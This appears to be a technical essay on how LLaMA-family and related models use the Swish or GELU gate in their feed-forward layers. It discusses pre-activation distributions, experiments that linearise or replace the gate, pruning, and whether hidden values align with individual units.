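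*nGPT* (2024) uses the same reasoning to set the spread deliberately in a transformer that keeps its hidden vectors and weight rows at unit length. The dot product of two random unit vectors with 4096 entries has an average size of about 0.012, which would make the remainder share only about 0.01%. The model therefore multiplies the pre-activations by the square root of the number of entries, here 64, which restores a spread of about 1 for random vectors.

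The formula can hold on average even when the inputs are not isotropic. RMSNorm fixes the squared length of n at 4096, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the vectors g_i ⊙ γ pointed in random directions, the mean square of z, averaged over rows of equal length, would therefore be ‖g_i ⊙ γ‖² for any distribution of inputs. Errors arise because training aligns particular rows with particular inputs. Because the length of n is fixed, no input can produce a pre-activation larger than 64 · ‖g_i ⊙ γ‖, which is 82 for the row in the example.

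Real inputs are far from isotropic. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, fed random tokens to LLaMA-3.2-1B and recorded the input to the feed-forward layer of the second block. For the first token of one sequence, entry 894 was 8.8, while every other entry was below 2 in absolute value. For the other four tokens, entry 894 was between −0.8 and 1.1. The outlier adds only 0.18 to a unit's gate input if the gate row's weight at that position is 0.02, but it adds 4.4 if the weight is 0.5, which moves the unit from the bend to the straight part of the curve for that token only.

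Correlated entries matter even without such outliers. Suppose one direction in the input space carries 10% of the input's mean square, with mean zero, and the other 90% is spread evenly. A gate row with a cosine of 0.1 to this direction then has a spread of 2.9, more than twice the estimated 1.28. Training may well align rows with such directions, and *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* states that weights and activations are clearly not independent in practice.

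We can drop the isotropy assumption by running the model over some text once and measuring the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the layer's inputs, with the gains included. Each unit's gate pre-activation then has mean g_i·μ and variance g_iᵀΣg_i, so μ and the 4096 × 4096 matrix Σ give the means and spreads of all 11,008 units in a LLaMA-2-7B layer. Finding the tails requires recording the pre-activations themselves.

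### What a 70% negative share implies

If a normal distribution is negative 70% of the time, its mean lies 0.52 standard deviations below zero. The table applies this to three possible standard deviations: 0.64, 1.28 (the illustrative value) and 2.56. The rounded percentages are calculated for such a unit, not measured.

| Range of z | What Swish does there | s = 0.64 | s = 1.28 | s = 2.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
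| Below −4 | nearly zero | 0% | <1% | 15% |
| −4 to −0.5 | small negative output, with the minimum | 40% | 55% | 48% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | close to z/2 | 51% | 27% | 14% |
| 0.5 to 4 | bends towards z | 10% | 18% | 22% |
| Above 4 | within 2% of z | 0% | 0.01% | 2% |

Units with the same share of negative pre-activations can use quite different parts of the curve. At a spread of 0.64, half of the pre-activations lie where Swish is close to linear. At a spread of 2.56, the gate is nearly off on 15% of inputs and reaches its straight positive arm on 2%. In the middle column, the unit reaches that arm about once in 7,600 tokens.

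The histograms of Wu and colleagues also pool all the units in a layer, so a pooled figure of 70% negative could mean that every unit is negative on 70% of inputs, or that half the units are negative on 50% and the other half on 90%. With a ReLU-like gate and normally distributed pre-activations, the remainder share would be 37% for every unit in the first case. In the second, it would be 18% for the units that are negative on 50% of inputs and 69% for those that are negative on 90%.

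### Units with structure below zero

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, recorded each unit's gate pre-activations in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B on text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They shifted and scaled each unit's values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then computed the Wasserstein distance to a standard normal distribution, which is the average distance the values have to move to become normally distributed. The units with the largest distances are called *Wasserstein neurons*. Because of the rescaling, the distances describe only the shape of each distribution, not its mean or spread.

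These units also separate similar inputs unusually well. Kong and colleagues drew pairs of input vectors and divided the difference between a unit's two pre-activations by the distance between the inputs, after normalising both. The units with the highest average ratio are largely the ones with the highest Wasserstein distance. In every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 67% to 83% of the units in the top 1% on either measure are in the top 1% on both. The same overlap between Wasserstein distance and simple asymmetry is only 24% to 53%.

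In models with smooth gates, much of the departure from a normal distribution lies below zero. Kong and colleagues illustrate this with a unit in Pythia 1.4B, which has ordinary GELU layers without a value projection. The unit has a main peak near zero and several other bumps in the negative range. A comparable unit in OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, has its main peak below zero and extra structure in the positive tail. This is probably because ReLU turns every negative pre-activation into zero, which erases the differences among them. GELU and Swish preserve some of these differences and pass gradients back, so training can shape the negative range. The comparison is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because the two models differ in more than their activation function.

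To test whether the negative pre-activations matter, Kong and colleagues set them to zero just before Swish in the 1% of units per layer with the largest Wasserstein distances (about 143 of 14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B). Since Swish never falls below −0.278, this changes each gate output by at most 0.278.

For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of random units, and to the units with the *smallest* Wasserstein distances. They added more of the latter until perplexity on WikiText-2 matched the main experiment's. This took 40% of the units in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

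They measured grammar with two collections of sentence pairs, BLiMP and TSE. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and the model is right if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The last row for each model gives the average score, computed from their tables, on eight tests of science questions, reasoning, reading comprehension and truthfulness.

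| Model | Test | Unchanged | 1% Wasserstein neurons | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| | Other abilities | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| | Other abilities | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
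| | Other abilities | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

In Llama and Mistral, removing the negative values of the Wasserstein neurons, 1% of the units, lowers accuracy on TSE, a grammar test, almost to chance, while other abilities suffer far less. The same change to a random 1% of units has almost no effect on grammar. Qwen fits this pattern poorly because its grammar scores fall less, and its other abilities decline slightly more than with the random units. The negative values matter in all three models, but the evidence for a special link with syntax is good only in Llama and Mistral.

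In Llama, the extra prediction errors fall mainly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, not on nouns or main verbs. The early layers are the most sensitive. Intervening in only the first four raises the error by 20% on sentences with words such as "ever", which usually need a negation or a question. The units also acquire their unusual shape early in training. In Pythia, their Wasserstein distances rise sharply within about 50 billion tokens, and the intervention does more damage at checkpoints where the distances are larger.

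In a variant of the experiment that tests the curve more directly, Kong and colleagues replaced Swish with the straight line z for positive pre-activations only, and performance barely changed. This replacement changes the gate output at z by z·sigmoid(−z), the same amount by which setting Swish to zero changes it at −z. The two interventions are therefore equally large at equal distances from zero, but only the one below zero does much harm. Either these units have more pre-activations below zero than above it, or the model relies more on the gate's output there. Applying both changes to a unit would turn its gate into a ReLU.

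Zeroing the positive pre-activations of the Wasserstein neurons did more damage than zeroing the negative ones, so the positive side still carries most of the information. Reversing the sign of the gate output below zero had the largest effect, raising perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277 when 2% of the units were changed. Kong and colleagues take this as evidence that the sign itself matters, because the size of the output stays the same. But reversing a number's sign changes it twice as much as zeroing it, so some of the additional damage was to be expected.

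The models also differ in how they use the negative range. In one Pythia unit, eight of the ten most strongly separated pairs of tokens had two negative pre-activations of different sizes. In Llama, most of the strongly separated pairs have one positive and one negative pre-activation, although negative pairs are more common in early layers than in later ones. Most strongly separated pairs in Llama's Wasserstein neurons therefore fall on opposite sides of the bend, where a straight line fits badly. Kong and colleagues consider the layer-by-layer link between negative pairs and grammatical errors only suggestive, because their intervention erases the difference within such pairs by construction.

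### Different units, different parts of the curve

The units in a LLaMA-family model don't all use the same region of the Swish curve. Most pre-activations in the pooled histograms are below zero, but pooling makes it impossible to distinguish units whose pre-activations stay near zero from units whose gates rarely open. A small group of units, such as the Wasserstein neurons, can also matter a great deal while hardly affecting a layer's averages.

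On a few tokens, a few units reach the straight positive part of the curve, and averaging over tokens hides this too. An earlier explanation of extreme outputs in such models assumed that Swish behaves almost like the identity on the tokens that trigger those outputs, as it would if all the relevant pre-activations were large and positive. Mao and colleagues found this approximately true in only one of six models. They show that instead, as the outlier entry grows, units with a positive gate weight on that entry move up the straight part of the curve, while units with a negative weight output almost nothing. In the second block of LLaMA-3.2-1B, one unit then accounts for almost the entire output.

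Existing measurements also vary with depth, but they don't show how much of that variation comes from the gate. Zhang and colleagues found that unit outputs grow from layer to layer, but the growth could come from the gate, the value or the down column. In *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, Yang, Kim and Kim (2024) recorded extreme products mainly in early and late layers and on a couple of tokens per sequence, such as the start marker or a line break. Their measurements don't isolate the gate's share either.

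### What is known about Gemma

Yang and colleagues also measured Gemma-7B, using 512 samples of C4, and found the same pattern of extreme products in early and late layers. These values are maxima of the product, so they don't establish the range of GELU's inputs.

Liu and colleagues tested CATS, a method that keeps the units with the largest gate outputs for each token. When it removed 60% of the units, Gemma-3-12B's average score on six benchmarks fell from 77.9 to 76.4, a smaller loss than in any of the nine SwiGLU models in the study. Llama-3-8B's score, for example, fell from 70.1 to 65.9. This might mean that many of Gemma's gate outputs are close to zero, but its perplexity on WikiText rose from 7.4 to 34.0 under the same treatment, so the removed units did affect its predictions. Even gate outputs near zero wouldn't show which part of the curve Gemma uses, because GELU is small both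 near z = 0, where the unit is nearly bilinear, and below about −2, where it is nearly off.

We can't infer the distribution of Gemma's pre-activations from the LLaMA-2 figures. Gemma has different weights and gains, so its share of negative pre-activations may differ from LLaMA-2's 70%. Even with equal spreads, the two models' units would not be equally far from bilinear, because a GELU unit with a spread of 1.28 is about as far from bilinear as a Swish unit with a spread of 2.2, provided their means match after the same rescaling. Gemma's weights are public, so anyone can compute ‖g_i ⊙ γ‖ for all of its units, but finding their means requires running the model on text.

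## Do trained models depend on the gate's nonlinearity and on the unit basis?

Language models with bilinear feed-forward layers reach almost the same loss as SwiGLU models, so Swish is not needed to train a good model. A model trained with Swish may still rely on it, because its weights have adapted to that gate. Changing the gate in a frozen model would test this, but most of the available experiments retrain the model with the new gate, which tests only whether a model can be trained well without Swish.

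### Straightening the gate

Pearce and colleagues turned TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens, into a bilinear model by steadily lowering the Swish parameter β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text. They then trained the bilinear model on another 280 million tokens. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the same text with β fixed at 1, since the change of text could itself affect the loss. The bilinear model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than the second copy's, so its perplexity was about 5% higher. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped, and Pearce and colleagues tried only one schedule.

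The conversion used about 0.013% as many tokens as the original pretraining, but the change to the gate was large. At z = −4, for example, the gate output is −0.07 when β is 1 and −2 when β is 0. Lowering β opens gates that were nearly closed, and the other weights have to compensate. The remaining 0.05 measures how well the other weights did this, rather than how much the original model used the bend in Swish.

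Pearce and colleagues also trained six-layer models with about 30 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table gives the models' final losses. ReGLU is the gated layer with ReLU in place of Swish.

| Training budget | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal epochs | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

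When both models train on the same amount of data, SwiGLU's loss is 1.2% lower than the bilinear model's, and SwiGLU reaches the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs. When they train for the same amount of time, the difference almost disappears because the bilinear layer is faster to compute. As Pearce and colleagues acknowledge, this result depends on the software, and more efficient code for Swish could change it. A sharper bend in the gate function doesn't help by itself, since the ReGLU model's loss is closer to the bilinear model's than to SwiGLU's.

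Children's stories are an easy test, so larger models trained on ordinary web text would be more informative. Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear models with 162 million and 335 million parameters on about 32 billion tokens of FineWeb, a web-text collection, but did not report matching SwiGLU models. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that a bilinear variant with 500 million parameters, also trained on FineWeb, needed about 4% more batches to match the loss. Allowing for several caveats, its author estimates a range from 15% worse to 10% better. These models also replaced the usual softmax attention, so the 4% does not isolate the effect of removing Swish.

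A gap of about 1% may matter more in larger models. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU in models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU's advantage grows with size to 1% of the training loss, which could be equivalent to 20% to 25% of the pretraining. However, squared ReLU removes Swish and also the separate value row, which a bilinear layer keeps. Because ReLU(z)² = ReLU(z)·z, a squared-ReLU unit is a ReGLU unit whose gate and value rows are the same. The result is a reason not to assume that a small gap at 30 million parameters stays small in larger models, though it does not predict the loss of a bilinear model with 30 billion parameters.

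### Making the gate a ReLU

Replacing Swish with ReLU has the opposite effect, making the gate less linear. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained gated models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters on 47 and 80 billion tokens. They also trained two hybrids, each with Swish on one side of zero and ReLU on the other. The table lists the validation losses.

| Gate for z < 0 | Gate for z > 0 | 1.5B | 3B |
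|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | Swish | 2.122 | 1.974 |
| Swish | z | 2.124 | 1.980 |
| 0 | Swish | 2.151 | 2.033 |
| 0 | z | 2.161 | 2.043 |

Almost all of Swish's advantage over ReLU comes from its values for negative inputs. In the 3B model, replacing Swish with zero for negative inputs raises the loss by 0.059, while replacing it with z for positive inputs raises the loss by only 0.006. This matches what Kong and colleagues found in frozen models, where a few units depended heavily on their negative pre-activations and hardly at all on the gate's exact shape for positive ones.

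The ReLU model may instead have a higher loss because some of its units stopped learning during training. A ReLU gate has zero slope below zero, so a unit whose pre-activation is always negative receives no gradient. Many gate rows in the 1.5B ReLU model had shrunk to less than a thousandth of the average length, which leaves their units useless. A ReLU gate might do nearly as well if all of its units worked.

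Lomeli and colleagues tested this by randomly setting the gate's output for negative pre-activations to either Swish's value or zero during training, so gradients could reach every unit. They then switched to ReLU for the last 5% of training. With Swish chosen 30% of the time, the 3B model reached a validation loss of 1.992, compared with 2.043 for training with ReLU throughout and 1.974 for Swish. Most of ReLU's disadvantage therefore comes from the difficulty of training with it.

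The same experiment shows that a short period of retraining can hide how much a trained model depends on its gate. The 3B model had a loss of 1.995 when its random gate chose between Swish and zero with equal probability. Replacing that gate with ReLU without changing the weights raised the loss to 2.753. In a run that used ReLU for the last 5% of training steps, the loss was 1.994. The learning rate during those steps was at most a sixtieth of its peak, so small updates were enough to adapt the weights to ReLU.

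Models pretrained normally with Swish adapt less easily. Switching them to ReLU made the loss jump and then recover quickly, but the result was no better than training with ReLU from the start. About 80% of the gate outputs in the adapted 1.5B model were exactly zero, compared with 95% in the model trained with ReLU throughout.

*Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) reports a similar ranking in small models with a mask-based gated layer. Swish learned fastest and finished slightly ahead of GELU. ReLU learned more slowly, but its average accuracy ended up comparable to that of a standard SwiGLU layer. The choice between the two smooth gates, Swish and GELU, thus seems to make little difference to performance.

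A model with a hard gate needs fewer hidden values for each token. In *Efficient LLM Inference Using Dynamic Input Pruning and Cache-Aware Masking*, Federici, Belli and colleagues (2024) compared Mistral-7B, a SwiGLU model, with TurboSparse-Mistral, a version retrained with ReLU. For each token, they kept the largest hidden values and set the rest to zero. They could zero about 50% of the values in Mistral-7B before its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 1%, compared with more than 90% in the ReLU version.

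Federici and colleagues also trained small networks to predict which hidden values would be small, so that a phone could avoid loading the corresponding weights. At 50% pruning, relying on these predictions lowered Mistral-7B's MMLU score by almost 10% but had almost no effect on the ReLU version's score. They suggest that predicting a ReLU zero only requires the sign of one projection, while the size of a SwiGLU hidden value depends on both the gate and value branches.

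The gate alone may not explain the difference, because the TurboSparse models also apply ReLU to the value projection and went through extensive retraining. Their hidden values would often be exactly zero even if training had not concentrated the computation in a few units, and pruning a value that is already zero doesn't change the output.

### Closing the positive side

Both Swish and ReLU grow without limit for positive z. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* tests a gate called MemGLU, which does not:

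φ(z) = c · tanh(z) / cosh(z).

This function rises to a peak of c/2 at z = 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. For negative z, it has the same shape upside down. The experiment compared MemGLU with SwiGLU in models of 9 million and 30 million parameters, with three random seeds at each size. The two models in each pair started from the same weights and trained on the same data in the same order. The constant c gave both gates the same typical output size at the start of training.

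MemGLU's final loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's at 9 million parameters (5.720 against 5.727) and 0.12% higher at 30 million (3.558 against 3.554). At each size, the difference had the same sign in all three pairs. The smaller models are a weak test because they were trained on only 50 million tokens and ended with a perplexity of about 300. The larger ones were trained on 500 million tokens and ended with a perplexity of about 35.

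The result matters for the basis because these small models did almost equally well without a counterpart to the even-gated piece that fixes the gate rows of a SwiGLU layer. MemGLU has no such piece because its gate is an odd function, so without biases a MemGLU layer gives the same output for x and −x, as a bilinear layer does.

MemGLU still has definite gate rows. Its power series begins z − (5/6)z³ and has infinitely many terms, so the argument for Swish also applies, with odd powers in place of even ones. It determines each gate row up to its sign, which the down column can absorb. A definite set of units therefore requires a gate that is not a polynomial, but the gate doesn't have to be Swish.

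Frozen SwiGLU models from the same experiment were much more sensitive to changes in the gate. The table shows how much their loss rose when the gate changed only above z = 0.88.

| Change to Swish above z = 0.88 | 9M | 30M |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the output constant | 0.032 | 0.122 |
| Let the output decay smoothly | 0.093 | 0.303 |
| Set the output to zero | 0.403 | 0.960 |

In the 30M SwiGLU model, 5% of pre-activations were above 0.88, but they produced 51% of the sum of squared gate outputs and 55% of the sum of squared hidden values. In the MemGLU model, 4% of pre-activations were above 0.88, and they produced 9% of the sum of squared hidden values. The models reached similar losses with different distributions of hidden values. Each had adapted to its own gate, which is why a gate that works from the start of training can fail badly when swapped in after training.

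### The experiment with a frozen model and a straight gate

The frozen tests so far make the gate less linear. They show that trained models are sensitive to the gate's shape, but a bilinear layer might still imitate the original gate well. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (TEAL) calls replacing Swish with ReLU "degenerate" without further training, even though the two functions never differ by more than 0.278. A small change can evidently do harm when it affects every unit in every layer at once.

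To settle how much a trained model uses the gate's nonlinearity, one could replace each gate with its best-fitting straight line a + bz, leave all other weights unchanged, and compare the model's loss before and after. Fitting the lines on real text, with each input weighted by the square of the unit's value, would require two numbers per unit (22,016 for a LLaMA-2-7B layer) and no retraining.

Setting β to 0 in a frozen model would be a much worse test, because it gives every unit the line z/2, which can be far from the best-fitting line. For a ReLU gate whose pre-activations have mean −1 and standard deviation 1, replacing the gate with z/2 causes a mean squared error of 0.50 in its output. Deleting the unit causes an error of 0.075, and using the best-fitting line reduces this to 0.043. A frozen model with β = 0 could perform very badly even if the best-fitting lines would have worked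 well.

Small errors in early layers change the inputs of later layers, so the loss could rise for reasons that have little to do with the bend. The experiment would also need a control that adds random noise with the same mean square as the fitting error, to measure how much an error of that size raises the loss by itself. Replacing the gates in one layer at a time would show which layers account for the increase.

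None of the papers discussed here runs this experiment. The closest is *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), which replaces whole feed-forward layers in trained models with a fitted linear map Wx + b. It records the loss at each token with the original layer and with the linear map, then trains a small classifier to choose which of the two to use for each token. Replacing the whole layer removes the multiplication of gate and value along with the gate's nonlinearity, so the result can't distinguish a bilinear layer from a SwiGLU layer. Comparing losses token by token would still be useful for straight gates, because a unit that opens only for a rare word hardly affects the average loss.

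If replacing the gate's curve with a straight line left the loss almost unchanged, the trained layers would be close to bilinear on real text. Their units would still be unique in exact arithmetic, but a different set of units could compute nearly the same output where the weights allowed it. A large rise in the loss would mean that the model relies on the gate's nonlinearity, which rules out such alternative sets.

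### Do hidden values line up with units?

A model can depend on the nonlinearity of its gates without representing anything useful in single units. A *rotation control* tests whether the hidden values are concentrated in particular units. It multiplies one token's hidden vector h by a random rotation matrix R, which preserves the vector's length, and compares the entries of h with those of Rh. If only a few entries of h are large, the rotation spreads them over all the coordinates, and the entries of Rh are roughly normally distributed. If h has no special relation to the units, the two sets of entries look alike.

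Kurtosis measures the difference, and so does sparsity, for example the share of the squared length in the smaller half of the entries. Two details affect both measures:

- Each hidden value should first be multiplied by the length of its down column, since its scale is otherwise arbitrary.
- The comparison should use one token at a time. If some tokens have much longer hidden vectors than others, a pooled histogram has heavy tails even after a perfect rotation.

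The table gives both measures for several idealised distributions. In the last two rows, gate pre-activations and values are independent normal variables with mean zero, which is roughly true of a wide layer with random weights. The table's entries are original calculations, not measurements.

| Distribution of hidden values | Kurtosis | Squared length in the smaller half |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, as after a random rotation | 3 | 7.1% |
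| Laplace | 6 | 3.3% |
| Random bilinear layer | 9 | 1.6% |
| Random layer with ReLU gates | 18 | 0% |

A random, untrained bilinear layer would pass the rotation control easily, even without Swish or GELU, because rotation lowers its kurtosis from 9 to about 3. A ReLU gate raises the kurtosis before rotation to 18, also without training. So a positive result shows only that hidden values align with units, not what caused the alignment.

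The Laplace-like hidden values of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B fall below the level of the random bilinear layer, so their shape alone is no evidence that training concentrated information in units. It also doesn't show that training reduced the alignment, because the histograms pool many tokens and units and a visual fit reveals little about the extreme tails. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* offers a related explanation for the shape, which is that multiplying a random normal vector by a random normal matrix already gives a Laplace-like distribution.

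Pruning seems to offer more direct evidence, because it measures the effect on the model. TEAL sets small entries to zero in the input of every weight matrix, including the attention matrices. On Llama-3-8B, removing 40% of the entries raised perplexity from 5.87 to 6.21, and removing 50% raised it to 6.67. In the feed-forward layers, the hidden values, which are the input of the down projection, tolerated the most pruning, followed by the input of the gate projection and then that of the value projection. The paper attributes the hidden values' tolerance to the Laplace shape of their distribution. It suggests that the gate projection tolerates more pruning than the value projection because Swish makes errors in negative gate pre-activations less important.

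However, TEAL could also prune the input to the gate and value projections, which comes from the residual stream, where the architecture doesn't privilege any coordinates. Tolerance for pruning is therefore a poor test for a privileged basis. As the table shows, even if the hidden values were normally distributed, with no preference for any unit, removing the smaller half would discard only 7.1% of the squared length. This may explain Mistral-7B's tolerance for losing half of its hidden values better than specialised units do.

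A better test would rotate the hidden vector, remove the smallest entries, rotate back, and compare the loss with that of ordinary pruning at the same rate. If units matter, pruning in the rotated coordinates should raise the loss clearly more. None of the pruning papers discussed here includes this comparison. The run-time rotations used in quantisation are the closest evidence. They make the largest hidden values much smaller by spreading them out, which shows that those values are concentrated in a few units, but the most extreme ones occur on only a few tokens.

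### Product, gate or optimiser?

If a rotation control found more alignment with the unit basis in a trained SwiGLU model than in a layer with random weights, training would have strengthened the alignment, but the gate's nonlinearity would be only one possible cause. The elementwise product also favours single units in bilinear models, which have no gate nonlinearity, and the optimiser may favour them in any architecture.

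The evidence about the optimiser comes from the residual stream. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the stream's special coordinates to Adam and confidently ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes.

Rotating the coordinates can change the direction of Adam's step, because Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size. Suppose the gradient with respect to two weights is (1, 0.1). Ordinary gradient descent moves opposite to (1, 0.1) however the coordinates are rotated. Adam's first step reduces both entries to the same size, so it moves opposite to (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45°, the same gradient is (0.78, −0.64), and Adam moves opposite to (1, −1). Converted back to the original coordinates, this step is opposite to (1, 0), which is 45° away from the step Adam takes without the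 rotation.

*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* describes a test of this. Rotating a network's parameters, training it with stochastic gradient descent, and then undoing the rotation produces the same network as training without the rotation, but doing this with Adam produces a different network. Comparing models trained with the two optimisers can therefore isolate Adam's contribution, as the 2023 study had suggested.

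Applying the residual-stream result to hidden units requires further evidence. The hidden side of a gated layer has much less freedom to rotate, which leaves fewer equivalent solutions for Adam to select from. Where freedom remains, for instance among units with nearly equal gate rows, Adam could select a particular set of value rows, and the gate could be mistaken for the cause. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, Adam could also favour those with a few large entries.

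Comparing the SwiGLU model with a bilinear model separates these causes, provided both have the same size, training data, starting weights and optimiser. Both models multiply gate and value unit by unit, and both use Adam. If their hidden values line up with units equally well, the nonlinearity of Swish has added no measurable alignment. If the SwiGLU model shows more alignment, Swish is responsible, directly or through its effect on training. Repeating the comparison with an optimiser that treats all directions alike would show how much Adam contributes.

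The bilinear TinyLlama would be a poor choice for this control because its weights come from a SwiGLU model, and 400 million further tokens of training may not have erased any alignment they already had. A bilinear model trained from scratch would avoid this problem.

An informal comparison posted online covered small bilinear, SwiGLU and ReLU networks trained from scratch with Adam, each with 64 hidden units. The tasks were addition and multiplication modulo 97 and finding the next point on a cycle of 400. All three kinds of network solved the tasks. The bilinear networks had the most regular tables of outputs, and SwiGLU was usually between bilinear and ReLU. But these tables would be the same for any set of hidden units that computed the same function, so they contain no information about alignment with units.

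The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because the two networks received their inputs differently. The bilinear network multiplied a projection of one input number by a projection of the other, while each projection in the SwiGLU network took both numbers. The bilinear network therefore had the tasks' pairwise structure built in, which may explain its more regular tables. The results are compatible with bilinear layers favouring simple pairwise functions, but the tasks are too small and structured to show this for language.

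The TinyStories models of Pearce and colleagues would allow a better first test. They come in bilinear, ReGLU and SwiGLU versions of the same size, trained on the same stories. The published comparison covers only their losses and training efficiency. Running the rotation control on all three would take little computation.
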